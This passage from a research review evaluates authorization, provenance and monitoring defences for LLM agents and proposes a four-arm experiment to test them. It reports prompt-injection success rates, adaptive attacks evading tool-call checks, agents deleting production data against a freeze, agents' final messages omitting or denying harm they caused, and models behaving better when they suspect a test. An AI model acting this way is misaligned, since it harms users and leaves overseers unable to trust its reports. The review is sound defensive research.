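Permission can become outdated just as data can. Suppose A prepares an edit to incident 17 at 09:45, and the manager reassigns the incident at 09:50. If A's edit reaches the queue at 09:51, its token still has a valid signature and has not expired. A check of the data's version also passes, because the incident's severity has not changed.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines 17 security advisories about flaws, since fixed, in three agent products. In 12, the approval had never covered the action the software carried out. In the other 5, an approval remained in force after the facts behind it had changed, for example because someone had rewritten the approved script.

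Santos-Grueiro proposes that at least one complete justification must hold when an effect takes place. It must include a live approval for that exact action, and any facts or earlier steps the approval depends on must still be valid. Checking these conditions separately is not enough. Suppose a manager gives approval 3 for version 7 of a ticket. The ticket then changes to version 8, and the manager gives approval 4 for the new version but later withdraws approval 4.

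| Approval | Still live | Covers the current version |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | yes | no |
| 4 | no | yes |

A careless check finds a live approval and finds an approval for the current version, so it allows the change. But no live approval covers version 8. In symbols, the careless check tests whether

∀ condition ∃ approval that meets it,

while the correct one tests whether

∃ approval that meets ∀ conditions.

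*Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) points out that software can compare versions before writing and still overwrite a change that arrives between the two steps. The check and the write therefore have to be one indivisible operation. Santos-Grueiro's system, CommitGate, does this inside the service that makes the change. If a different service manages approvals, that service issues a short-lived, single-use reservation for the exact action, and the write uses it up.

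Telling the agent about a revocation reduces unauthorized effects but does not reliably prevent them. In tests with five models whose instructions stated the rule, a timely notice prevented nearly all such effects for the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models, and fewer for Qwen and Gemma. Without a notice, all five mostly completed their tasks with unauthorized effects, even when they could have looked up the change.

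In coding tasks, a publishing service that checked only the resource accepted all 12 releases whose approval had been withdrawn, while the service protected by CommitGate refused all 12. After 11 of those refusals, the agents instead published to a test environment, for which they had separate approval. CommitGate added less than a millisecond on average to an operation that took about 50 milliseconds.

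Delegation makes revocation harder because one permission can depend on another. In an example from *ResidualAuth* (2026), an agent has two grants to post in a channel, and the channel's owner later revokes a manager's permission. The agent loses access if both grants came from that manager, but keeps it if one came directly from the owner. Before the revocation, the agent's permissions look the same in both cases, so the system has to record who granted each one and on what authority.

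*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a counter that increases when an agent's effective authority changes. The reference monitor refuses any token with an old counter value. In the incident queue, reassigning incident 17 would raise A's counter and invalidate A's pending edit. But this works only if the monitor has the current counter value. If notice of the reassignment arrived late, the monitor would accept the old token.

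### Holding an effect until it would become irreversible

Some requests are hard to judge when they arrive because the evidence comes later. In an example from *Kairos*, a setup guide tells a coding agent to install a script that runs whenever the agent saves a version of its work. Many projects need such scripts, so refusing them all would block legitimate work. Kairos holds the change and lets the agent continue on a separate copy of the files. When the script runs and tries to send out a private key, Kairos refuses the transfer and discards the script.

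Kairos runs the agent in a virtual machine and monitors its file and network operations at the machine's boundary. This covers scripts the agent writes, which a check on tool calls alone might miss. A fixed policy allows an action if the values that determine what it does, such as a recipient or a command, come from trusted sources and its data is permitted to go to its destination. A language model or a person decides on the remaining actions based on the user's task and the sequence of events.

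On the AgentDojo benchmark, Kairos reduced the success rate of planted instructions from 47.0% to 2.7% for an agent running on GPT-4.1. In the harmless runs, the policy released 83% of actions without consulting the second model. On a related benchmark, an attacker that rewrote its instructions over six rounds succeeded in 8.8% of cases, compared with 52.4% without a defence. The remaining successes involved tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document. The second model mistook the document's instructions for the user's own, although the design is meant to prevent content from being treated as authority.

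The benchmarks simulate their tools, so the researchers connected Kairos through an adapter instead of using its virtual machine. The experiments therefore test Kairos's decisions more than its ability to contain an agent. Like OpenAgentFlow and AGATE, Kairos recognizes values by matching text, so an agent can disguise them. It also cannot hold a request whose answer the agent needs before continuing, such as a request to fetch a web page.

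Holding an action also makes it more likely that the permission for it will be outdated when it runs. If A's edit waits ten minutes, the manager could reassign the incident in that time. A combined design should therefore check the authorization again when it releases the action.

### Checking consequences and purpose

None of these checks deals with harm done entirely within an agent's scope, such as A's overstated 4. One response is to examine the effects an action would have. The Sentinel system in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) keeps a graph of an organization's data and relationships. Before an outgoing tool call runs, Sentinel applies it to a copy of the graph and checks the result against seven rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or asks for clarification.

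A similar check could apply A's 4 to a copy of the incident queue and detect that the escalation slot moves from B to A. To decide whether the move is wrong, the check would need a rule against overstatements that push another incident out of the slot, like the one Kanchi suggests.

Such a rule is only as reliable as the facts in the graph, so the warranted severity must not come from A's own rating. If the graph calculates it from the signed scanner alert, the check gets a 2 and can refuse the change. This requires someone to define how alerts translate into severities, keep those rules current, and handle incidents that no scanner detected.

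*Agenra* (2026) states that its reference monitor works only if the application correctly describes what each tool does, classifies its sources and issues approvals.

Another response is to attach a purpose to each permission. *DelegateGuard* (2026) gives an agent a capability that specifies what the delegated work is for. The agent can pass the capability on and narrow it, but not widen it. Data can move only if the purpose, the data's labels, the operation and the destination are all compatible. DelegateGuard blocked all 10 test violations that a fixed list of permitted tools had allowed. It could stop A from sending incident data to a marketing tool, but a purpose check would accept the overstated rating of 4 because rating incident 17 is A's purpose.

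The purpose must also come from a reliable source. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), whoever starts the session declares the purpose in advance as a list of permitted actions and resources, which the model cannot revise. This makes the check predictable, but brings back the difficulty of knowing what a task will require before it starts.

Checking whether an action matches the user's intent is harder still. Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, argue that intent has no formal definition, so no system can verify it. They recommend reporting compliance with fixed rules as pass or fail, and reporting the match with the user's intent separately, as an estimate.

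Measuring which text influenced the agent does not establish whether an action was authorized either, because users often want an agent to act on something it has read. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) tested guardrails that use such measurements. When the researchers set the threshold to flag none of the test's harmless authorized cases, the guardrail missed 62.5% of unauthorized actions with one model and 75% with another.

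### Legitimate tasks that fail

Bhatia and Neuman describe an assistant that pays a deposit to reserve a flat and then has to submit the application documents. The letting agency's agent demands a complete bank history and biometric identification, which the user never agreed to share. A monitor correctly stops the process, but the user loses the deposit. A person could have negotiated, or decided that sharing the data was better than losing the money.

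This case is invented, and the position paper it comes from does not measure how often such failures happen. The experiments with Kairos and the email pipeline give some idea of how much legitimate work strict checks can block.

| Test | Configuration | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, no attack | no defence | 82.7% |
| AgentDojo, no attack | Kairos, refusing whatever its policy cannot approve | 42.7% |
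| AgentDojo, no attack | Kairos, with held actions and a second model | 85.1% |
| Email pipeline, forged approvals | authorization check | 50.9% |
| Email pipeline, forged approvals | authorization check and Observer | 92.6% |

The strict version of Kairos refuses actions that use a value from an untrusted source, such as a request to an address that the agent found in an email. Such actions are common in ordinary office work. The strict version stopped about as many attacks as the normal one, so the extra refusals did not measurably improve security on this benchmark.

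In the email pipeline, the Validator model caused the failures, not the authorization check. The forged approval led the Validator to reject about half of the legitimate tasks too. This share varied so much between the three runs that the true average could be anywhere from 28% to 70%. In the memory poisoning runs, where every task reached the policy lookup, the lookup itself refused no legitimate tasks.

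The Observer is one more call to the same model. It deletes claims of prior approval before the Validator reads them, which reduced the block rate for legitimate tasks from 49% to 7%. With the suspicious claims gone, the Validator approved about 4% of the unauthorized tasks, but the policy lookup stopped them. The forged claims in this test were blatant, and subtler ones would be harder to remove.

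Holding actions lowers the success rate of long tasks more, because later steps depend on the held ones. On a benchmark of open-ended tasks that contained planted attacks, agents under Kairos completed 37.1% of the users' tasks, compared with 55.5% without a defence. Tasks that had to continue past one held action kept 90% of their success rate, and those with two or more kept 62%.

Requiring several signers may also stop agents from acting on true claims. In one of Zhu and colleagues' experiments with a two-of-three rule, Claude Sonnet 5 took the protected action in only 0.8% of the cases where the claim was true.

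Bhatia and Neuman suggest attaching a remedy, such as cancelling a pending charge, to each token, so that it travels with the permission when one company's agent hands work to another's. No remedy can recover a deposit that the user has already forfeited, so they also want the system to explain what is at stake before it stops, and let the user decide. That works only if the user is available and does not approve out of habit. Bhatia and Neuman also suspect that easy remedies could tempt developers to weaken the original checks, though nobody has measured this.

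### Prototypes, products and draft standards

Many parts of the combined design exist, mostly as research prototypes. The Kairos researchers have published their code, and CommitGate works with unmodified LangChain, a popular framework for building agents.

*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) compares common agent frameworks against eight requirements, including narrower permissions at each handoff and enforcement outside the model. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of them by default. The authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, met some in part. Developers can add the missing checks themselves, and none of the three frameworks claims to be an authorization system.

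Dantuluri and Sundi also built a small broker that issues short-lived tokens, each limited to one subtask and one running program. In simulations with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised agent could reach an average of 1.5, compared with all 8,100 when agents passed on a broad credential. A stolen token still worked if the attacker could also impersonate the program it belonged to. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a related product called LLM Shield. Their measurements come from the broker, which they have not released, and do not show how well LLM Shield works.

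Rajagopalan and Rao (2026) describe in *Authenticated Workflows* a system that requires a valid signature and a policy check for each operation and has adapters for nine frameworks and protocols. They report no missed attacks and no false blocks in 174 test cases. Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, and outside researchers would need to repeat the tests before anyone could rely on those figures.

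Several established standards cover individual steps. OAuth Token Exchange can issue a token for acting on someone's behalf, and SPIFFE gives running programs identities that others can verify. Dantuluri and Sundi found no single standard that covers all eight of their requirements. Bhatia and Neuman cite two newer specifications. AuthZEN, a final specification from January 2026, separates authorization decisions from their enforcement. Verifiable Intent, an open specification from Mastercard and Google, ties an agent's purchases to limits the user has signed.

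*Agent Route Origin Authorization (AgentROA)* (Michalak, 2026) comes closer to the whole design. It combines a signed statement of an agent's scope, permissions that can only narrow at each handoff, and a signed receipt for each enforcement decision. Michalak submitted it as an individual draft to the internet's main standards body, but it expired without advancing.

In the view of Surapani and colleagues, existing systems mainly lack enforcement at the moment of each call and limits on combined actions. Single-task tokens do not limit combined actions, so several purchasing agents, each with a valid token, can still overspend a shared budget.

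## How the defences should be tested

Most experiments so far have tested one defence at a time, on tasks chosen to suit it. Kanchi's judge was never tested on a forged record, and MemLineage was tested without a monitoring agent. AGATE combines authorization with data tracking, but Zhang and colleagues could not isolate what the tracking contributed, partly because only one of their two platforms could refuse calls. They call for comparing each check alone and in every combination on a single platform, with the same model and tasks, covering both attacks and ordinary work. Monitoring and provenance need the same kind of comparison.

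### Four arms and five cases

Such an experiment could use the incident queue and have four arms: neither defence, monitoring only, provenance only, and both. In each arm, the experimenters stage the same five cases with the same agents, tasks and permissions. Every arm also has the same gate in front of the queue, and the gate blocks any change that a defence flags. Without a common gate, the experiment might compare a monitor that only raises alarms with a provenance check that blocks changes.

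| Case | What happens | Harmless counterpart | Defence that should catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain crossing | A lowers the severity of B's incident | the manager has just reassigned the incident to A, and the evidence supports the lower rating | monitoring, and provenance if the queue accepts ratings only with the owner's signature |
| False report within scope | A rates its own incident 4 when the alert supports a 2 | a new alert supports the 4 | monitoring, if the monitor receives the alert |
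| Forged state | somebody changes B's rating directly in the database | B makes the same change through the queue software | provenance |
| Outdated state | A acts on a rating or an assignment that has since changed | A acts before the change | provenance, if version numbers cover ratings and assignments |
| Violation spread over several agents | three agents each stay within their own limit but together overspend a shared budget | the same purchases fit within the budget | monitoring with a joined record |

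The harmless counterparts are necessary because a defence that refused every change would prevent the harm in all five cases but make the queue useless.

The last column is a prediction, and the experimenters should write down their own before the first run. The outdated-state case needs two versions, one with old data and one with old permission. A version number on the rating exposes an old rating, but it does not change when the manager reassigns the incident, so it cannot expose old permission. Santos-Grueiro found this kind of gap in real products, where an approval stayed in force after the facts behind it had changed.

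In these arms, the gate should not also look up each incident's owner, because the lookup would stop every plain crossing and leave the other defences nothing to catch. But an operator would probably install the lookup, since in Kanchi's evaluation it blocked as many crossings as the judge did and needed no model calls. A second round with the lookup on in all four arms would show what monitoring and provenance add to it. If monitoring catches only plain crossings, its advantage will disappear in that round.

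### Results that would count against each defence

Monitoring fails if plain crossings, false reports and overspending do as much harm with it as without it. It also fails if the monitor blocks the harmless counterparts about as often as the violations, because it is then responding to the type of action rather than to whether anyone authorized it. In the budget case, joining the records is useful only if a monitor that sees all three agents does better than one that judges each purchase separately.

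Provenance fails if a forged or outdated rating still decides who gets the escalation slot. The software is designed to refuse altered records, so whether B meets its deadline is a more informative measure than the number of forgeries accepted. If the gate rejects the forged rating but B still misses its deadline because the queue has no valid rating to use, the defence has detected the forgery without preventing the harm. Provenance would also fail in practice if it labelled so much ordinary work untrusted that the agents could not finish it.

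To show that both together add anything, the combination has to beat the better of the two defences, not just the arm with neither. Let *h*₀ be the harm rate without a defence, *h*ₘ the rate with monitoring and *h*ₚ the rate with provenance. If the two defences miss violations independently of each other, the expected harm rate with both is

*h*ₘ*h*ₚ / *h*₀.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that harm occurs in 60% of episodes without a defence, 30% with monitoring alone and 20% with provenance alone. If the two defences work independently, harm should occur in 0.30 × 0.20 / 0.60 = 10% of episodes when both are used. A measured rate of 20% would mean that monitoring adds nothing to provenance. A rate of 3% would mean that the defences strengthen each other, perhaps because the monitor uses the provenance labels well.

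The experimenters should make this comparison separately for each case. The combination will probably look better on average across all five simply because each defence covers cases the other does not. That wider coverage is useful, but it does not show that the defences work better together on any one violation.

The combination could even do worse than monitoring alone. When A signs an overstated 4, the valid signature may make the monitor less likely to flag the rating. The experimenters can test for this by running the arm with both defences twice, with and without provenance labels in the monitor's input. They can model the test on Hu's comparison of labelled and unlabelled claims.

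### What to measure

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Crossings | episodes in which an agent attempts a crossing, and episodes in which a crossing takes effect |
| Harm | episodes with a loss defined in advance, such as a missed deadline that the agent could have met |
| False blocks | refused legitimate actions, as a share of all legitimate actions attempted |
| Task completion | episodes in which the agents finish their assigned work correctly |
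| Detection delay | time from the first wrong action to the alarm, and from the alarm to the stop |
| Cost | extra model calls, waiting time, money and staff time per episode |

Tests should count attempted and completed unauthorized actions separately, because a gate can block an action without stopping agents from attempting it. Hagverdiyev calls any out-of-scope request a compromise and counts harmful execution only if the service carries out the request. In that study, 405 out-of-scope requests failed even though the broad credentials allowed them, so those failures should not be attributed to the narrower credentials.

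The experiment should also count harm separately from actions outside an agent's scope, because agent A can make agent B miss its deadline with a false report that is within A's scope. The schedule must give both agents enough time to finish, or missed deadlines will be counted as harm by A even when B would have missed them anyway.

After a false block, an agent might need only one retry or might fail the whole task, so the number of refusals is a poor measure of task completion. In Hagverdiyev's experiment, each agent had one chance to continue after a refusal. Under limited-scope credentials, Qwen3 4B made a safe next move in all 113 attempts, but Mistral 7B did so in only 83 of 154. Doing nothing also counted as safe, so a safe move does not show that the agent finished its task.

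An average detection delay can be misleading when some violations are never detected. If a monitor finds five of ten violations within a minute and misses the other five, its average delay is still under a minute. Tests should instead report the share of violations detected within a minute, within an hour, and before the damage becomes irreversible. They should measure these times from the first wrong action, since in AISI's incident the alert came three days after the misconduct began.

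### Reading harm from the final state

A program should determine whether harm occurred by inspecting the affected systems after each run, because the agents' own reports are unreliable. Wang and colleagues found that the agent's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash and in 18 of 49 with GPT-5.6-luna.

Using a language model to grade the runs could bias the results, because one of the defences is also a language model. Suppose A crosses in ten episodes. The monitoring agent blocks eight crossings but misreads the assignment in the other two, and the grader misreads it in the same way. The results would then show eight crossings, all of them blocked. These errors would favour monitoring over the provenance checks, which do not share the grader's mistakes. Kanchi avoids the problem by having a program count the crossings from the log.

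Tests of the final state have to examine more than the database. Hagverdiyev notes that disclosing information can do harm without changing any stored data, so Wang and colleagues also check sent mail and network logs. Some effects are also delayed. In one deployment that Zhang and colleagues studied, an effect appeared about 25 seconds after the tool had finished, so an immediate check would have missed it.

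A final snapshot can also omit a harmful change that an agent has reversed. If A lowers B's severity rating, takes the slot and then restores the rating, the only evidence is the log and B's missed deadline.

Scoring harm with code can also produce errors. In two of Wang and colleagues' replications, a malicious mail server copied every message, so any email counted as harm, however carefully the agent behaved.

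### Matched controls

ROGUE-AI, the framework that Wang and colleagues built to replicate reported incidents, pairs nearly every replication with a matched control, a copy that lacks only the suspected cause. One replication is based on a July 2025 incident in which Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's production database although the user had ordered a freeze on changes. According to the incident report, the cause was that development work and the live site shared a database. In the replication, the project's tests recreate a table in the production database, so an agent that runs them to check a repair wipes the live records. In the control, the same tests use a temporary database. Agents on current models wiped the records in about half of the incident sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions.

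For a given model, the effect of the hazard is

τ = Pr(harm | hazard present) − Pr(harm | hazard removed),

where the experimenter decides whether the hazard is present. Over all 108 replications, the five models tested caused harm in 18% to 33% of incident sessions and in at most 1% of control sessions.

This difference measures the hazard's effect only if an agent can cause the harm in the incident version, no agent can cause it in the control, and the two versions are otherwise identical. Wang and colleagues checked these conditions before the main runs. A scripted reckless agent had to trigger the harm check in the incident version but not in the control, and a scripted careful agent had to avoid triggering it. Software then compared the two versions' files, tools and prompts. In 7 replications, no control passed this comparison, so part of the difference measured in those replications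 may come from the control rather than the hazard.

The harmless counterparts in the incident queue would also serve as matched controls. If B misses its deadline as often when A's edit is legitimate as when it is not, the crossing does not cause the harm. The counterparts also supply the legitimate actions needed to measure false blocks.

### Defences in the rebuilt incidents

Wang and colleagues also ran 62 of the replications with defences taken from the incident reports or the vendors' fixes. For 25 of these replications, they wrote an adaptive variant, in which the hazard or attack takes a new form designed with the defence in mind. The table gives harmful sessions out of all finished sessions.

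| Defence | Version | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.6-sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels | original | 2/39 | 10/39 | 11/39 | 0/39 | 3/42 |
| Instructions or labels | adaptive | 0/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 |
| Checks on tool calls | original | 7/144 | 5/144 | 5/144 | 3/144 | 6/154 |
| Checks on tool calls | adaptive | 22/69 | 30/69 | 22/69 | 7/69 | 17/76 |
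| Simulated user confirms | original | 0/27 | 0/27 | 0/27 | 0/27 | 0/27 |
| Data-flow tracking | original | 0/27 | 0/27 | 0/27 | 0/27 | 0/33 |
| Data-flow tracking | adaptive | 0/12 | 1/12 | 2/12 | 0/12 | 0/14 |

The checks on tool calls, such as lists of permitted actions and spending caps, weakened the most under adaptation. Across the five models, harm rose from 26 of 730 sessions (4%) to 98 of 352 (28%). Wang and colleagues attribute most of these failures to checks that matched the form of an action, because the variant changed the form but kept the effect. The adaptive sessions cover only some of the defended replications, and those may be harder ones, which could explain some of the increase.

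Data-flow tracking performed better, with no harm in the original versions and at most 2 harmful sessions per model in the adaptive ones. This is encouraging for provenance because the method traces data to its source. But the row also includes combinations of defences, and data-flow tracking does not require signatures, so the result does not test authenticated provenance.

The table provides even less evidence about monitoring. Its row for instructions and labels combines a language model that monitors actions with rules in the prompt and markers around untrusted text, so the counts don't show how well the monitor worked by itself. The adaptive results in that row also come from only three sessions per model.

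Another comparison comes closer to testing the integrity of stored state. An agent's user had approved a tool, and somebody later changed the tool's description. When the approval depended on the tool's name, harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions. When software checked at every call that the description's hash matched the hash of the approved version, harm occurred in none of 16. That result is close to what the design guarantees, as is the refusal of a forgery, but the 15 harmful sessions show that the agents did not protect themselves without the hash check.

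User confirmation also prevented all harm, though the simulated user approved only actions the task called for and never tired of prompts. This defence had no adaptive variant. Its effect on task completion differed between models.

| Model | Completed without a defence | Completed with confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 94/234 (40%) | 7/27 (26%) |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 143/250 (57%) | 17/27 (63%) |
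| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 154/234 (66%) | 21/27 (78%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 120/234 (51%) | 21/27 (78%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 134/234 (57%) | 22/27 (81%) |

GPT-5.6-luna completed a smaller share of tasks with confirmation, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the agent waited at the prompt or the user declined a necessary step. The other four models completed a larger share with confirmation. Confirmation is unlikely to have made them more capable, but the two columns cover different sets of replications, so the confirmed tasks may have been easier for them. For the same reason, the fall for GPT-5.6-luna does not show exactly how much confirmation reduces task completion. Every arm of the four-arm experiment should therefore have the same tasks.

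### Replaying one request in every arm

An agent can make different choices each time it runs the same task. Suppose it attempts an unauthorized action in 30% of runs. With 20 runs per arm, it might by chance do so in eight runs in one arm and four in another, which would make the defence in the second arm look better than it is.

Hagverdiyev's paired replay removes this source of error:

1. An agent works on a task until it has read the hostile material.
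2. The software records the agent's next request, with its action, target and arguments.
3. The software restores the state from just before the request and submits the request under one authorization setting.
4. It repeats the third step for every other setting.

Any difference in outcome then comes from the authorization setting, because everything else is identical. For example, in the incident queue, a recorded request by A to lower B's severity could go through all four arms.

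Replay cannot measure every effect of a defence, because it reuses recorded requests. If a provenance check withholds a forged rating before A reads it, A may make a different request or none at all. What agents do after a refusal also differs between arms, so Hagverdiyev excluded those later steps from the paired comparison. The experiment therefore needs replay to test the gate's decisions and fresh runs to measure harm and task completion.

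Nor does pairing always make the estimate more precise. Let *X* be 1 if a request does harm under broad credentials and 0 if not, and let *Y* be the same for limited credentials. In Hagverdiyev's main experiment *Y* was always 0, so

Var(*X* − *Y*) = Var(*X*),

whether or not the two settings received the same requests. Pairing still ensures a fair comparison of individual requests, but in that experiment it did not reduce the number of runs needed.

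Experimenters should also record whether each agent encountered the hazard, because an agent that gives up before reaching it does no harm whether or not the defence works. In a smaller test in the same study, Hagverdiyev ran one small model on six AgentDojo tasks. Under broad credentials, the agent reached the planted instruction in only 15 of 24 runs, and in one task it never did.

### Tests against an attacker who adapts

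Testing with a fixed set of attacks measures how well a defence handles those attacks. Someone who knows the defence will try others, and so might an agent that has learned from earlier refusals. In an adaptive test, a red team (a group that plays the attacker) knows how the defence works and can revise its attempts after seeing the results. Kanchi did not run an adaptive test and proposes it as future work.

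Each arm needs its own red team effort. An attack designed to get past the monitor may do nothing to a signature check, so reusing it could make provenance look strong without testing it. The red team should try to make a violation look like assigned work in the monitoring arm, and to get false content into the system under a genuine signature in the provenance arm. In the arm with both defences, it has to do both at once, and the experiment should measure how much harder that is.

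The red team should have the same number of attempts and the same information in every arm of the experiment, because a longer search will usually find more weaknesses. It should develop its attacks on one set of tasks, and the experimenters should count successes on another. An attack should count as a success only if it still causes the original harm. Otherwise, the defence would be marked as failing when it let through an attack that had become harmless.

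### How many runs the experiment needs

If a defence lets no violations through in *n* independent runs, the true failure rate can still be above zero. The one-sided 95% upper bound *u* is the rate at which a clean result would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − *u*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *u* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Independent runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
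| 40 | 7.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

After ten runs without a failure, as in Kanchi's tests of the newer Claude models, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 26% (at 95% confidence). Showing at the same confidence that the rate is below 1% takes 299 runs with no failures, or 473 with one.

Test runs must be independent, but repeated runs of the same scenario usually are not. The older models Kanchi tested ran at temperature 0, which makes a model nearly deterministic. Repeating an episode with the same starting conditions would have added little, so Kanchi varied them. Hagverdiyev treats each scenario as one independent unit, so the sample has 128 units no matter how many times each scenario is run.

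The formula that equated nine judges with about two independent ones also applies to repeated runs of the same scenario. With three runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.5 between them, 299 sessions are equivalent to about 150 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 2%.

This affects how to read the zeros in ROGUE-AI's table. Each model normally ran three times per condition, so the 27 sessions with data-flow tracking represent only about nine replications. If all the sessions were independent, 0 of 27 would give an upper bound of about 10%. If the three runs in each replication always ended the same way, the effective sample would be nine and the bound would be 28%. The actual bound is somewhere between these figures.

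Running each scenario more times still helps to measure how often it goes wrong. In one replication, GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 1 of 3 sessions at first and in 12 of 30 when Wang and colleagues repeated it. The first three sessions could easily have included no harmful ones, or two.

Comparing two arms takes more runs as the difference gets smaller. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between harm rates *p* and *q* at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs roughly

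7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²

independent runs. In the invented example, monitoring reduced harm from 60% to 30%, which takes about 40 runs per arm to detect. Adding monitoring to provenance reduced it from 20% to 10%, which takes about 200. An experiment of the size of Kanchi's defence evaluation could therefore show that monitoring works but would probably miss what it adds to provenance.

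The experiment needs 200 runs for each of the 20 combinations of arm and case, and as many for the harmless counterparts, which makes 8,000 episodes per agent model. Kanchi's defence evaluation cost $242 for 360 episodes, or about $0.67 each. At that rate, running the agents would cost around $5,400 per model. That excludes the monitor, the red team and the work of writing enough distinct scenarios, which is probably harder than paying for the runs.

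### Weaknesses of the present studies

Kanchi's evaluation is the closest existing model for this experiment, but every episode has only two agents, so it cannot test whether agents combine against a third, pass responsibility along a chain, or overspend a budget shared by three. The ROGUE-AI replication of the Hugging Face message board had 70 agents, but it tested whether they would coordinate and did not compare monitoring with provenance.

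Ownership is also unusually clear in Kanchi's queue, because the assignment record names one owner for each incident and does not change during an episode. Kanchi acknowledges that this makes the task easier for both defences. A harder version would reassign incidents while agents are working on them, or define ownership by a rule that is open to interpretation. A monitoring agent might then do better than a lookup, or it might start refusing legitimate work.

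The evaluation used a single judge model with a single prompt, so its results could be specific to that model or prompt. The four-arm experiment should include several monitors, some from the same model family as the agents and some from others, because related models tend to make the same mistakes.

All of these environments are simulations. Wang and colleagues checked how much this matters by running ten replications of destructive actions in two real coding products, Codex CLI and Claude Code. Each product caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions, compared with 3 and 4 of 30 for the same models in the researchers' own software. The rates are similar, but all the harm in the products came from a single replication, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of failure.

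Models may also behave better when they recognize a test. Kanchi reports signs of this in Claude Opus 5.5 and therefore treats Claude Sonnet 5.5's refusals as the clearer evidence. In work by Wang and colleagues, three models that saw how each replication began identified the incident it copied in only 12 of 108 cases, but a model can suspect a test without recognizing the incident. If agents behave well in every arm because they suspect a test, there will be little harm for any defence to prevent. Staging the violations inside long stretches of ordinary work would make them harder to spot. Tests of forged state are less affected, because the experimenters introduce the forgery themselves and no agent has to misbehave.

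The last weakness is that Kanchi's software deleted the partial logs of 50 crashed episodes. Kanchi reran 44 of them from the same starting conditions and counted 2 others as crossings because the agent had crossed before the crash. An earlier evaluation of the defences had 30 retries with the same fault. If the deleted logs contained other crossings, the defences achieved slightly more than the results suggest. Kanchi has since changed the software to keep failed attempts.

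The results of the four-arm experiment should include every episode that starts, even if it ends in a crash or an empty reply. Hagverdiyev did this in the AgentDojo test, where 32 of 96 runs ended with an invalid response. If the experimenters dropped such runs, a defence that often caused agents to crash or return empty replies could appear to have no effect on task completion.
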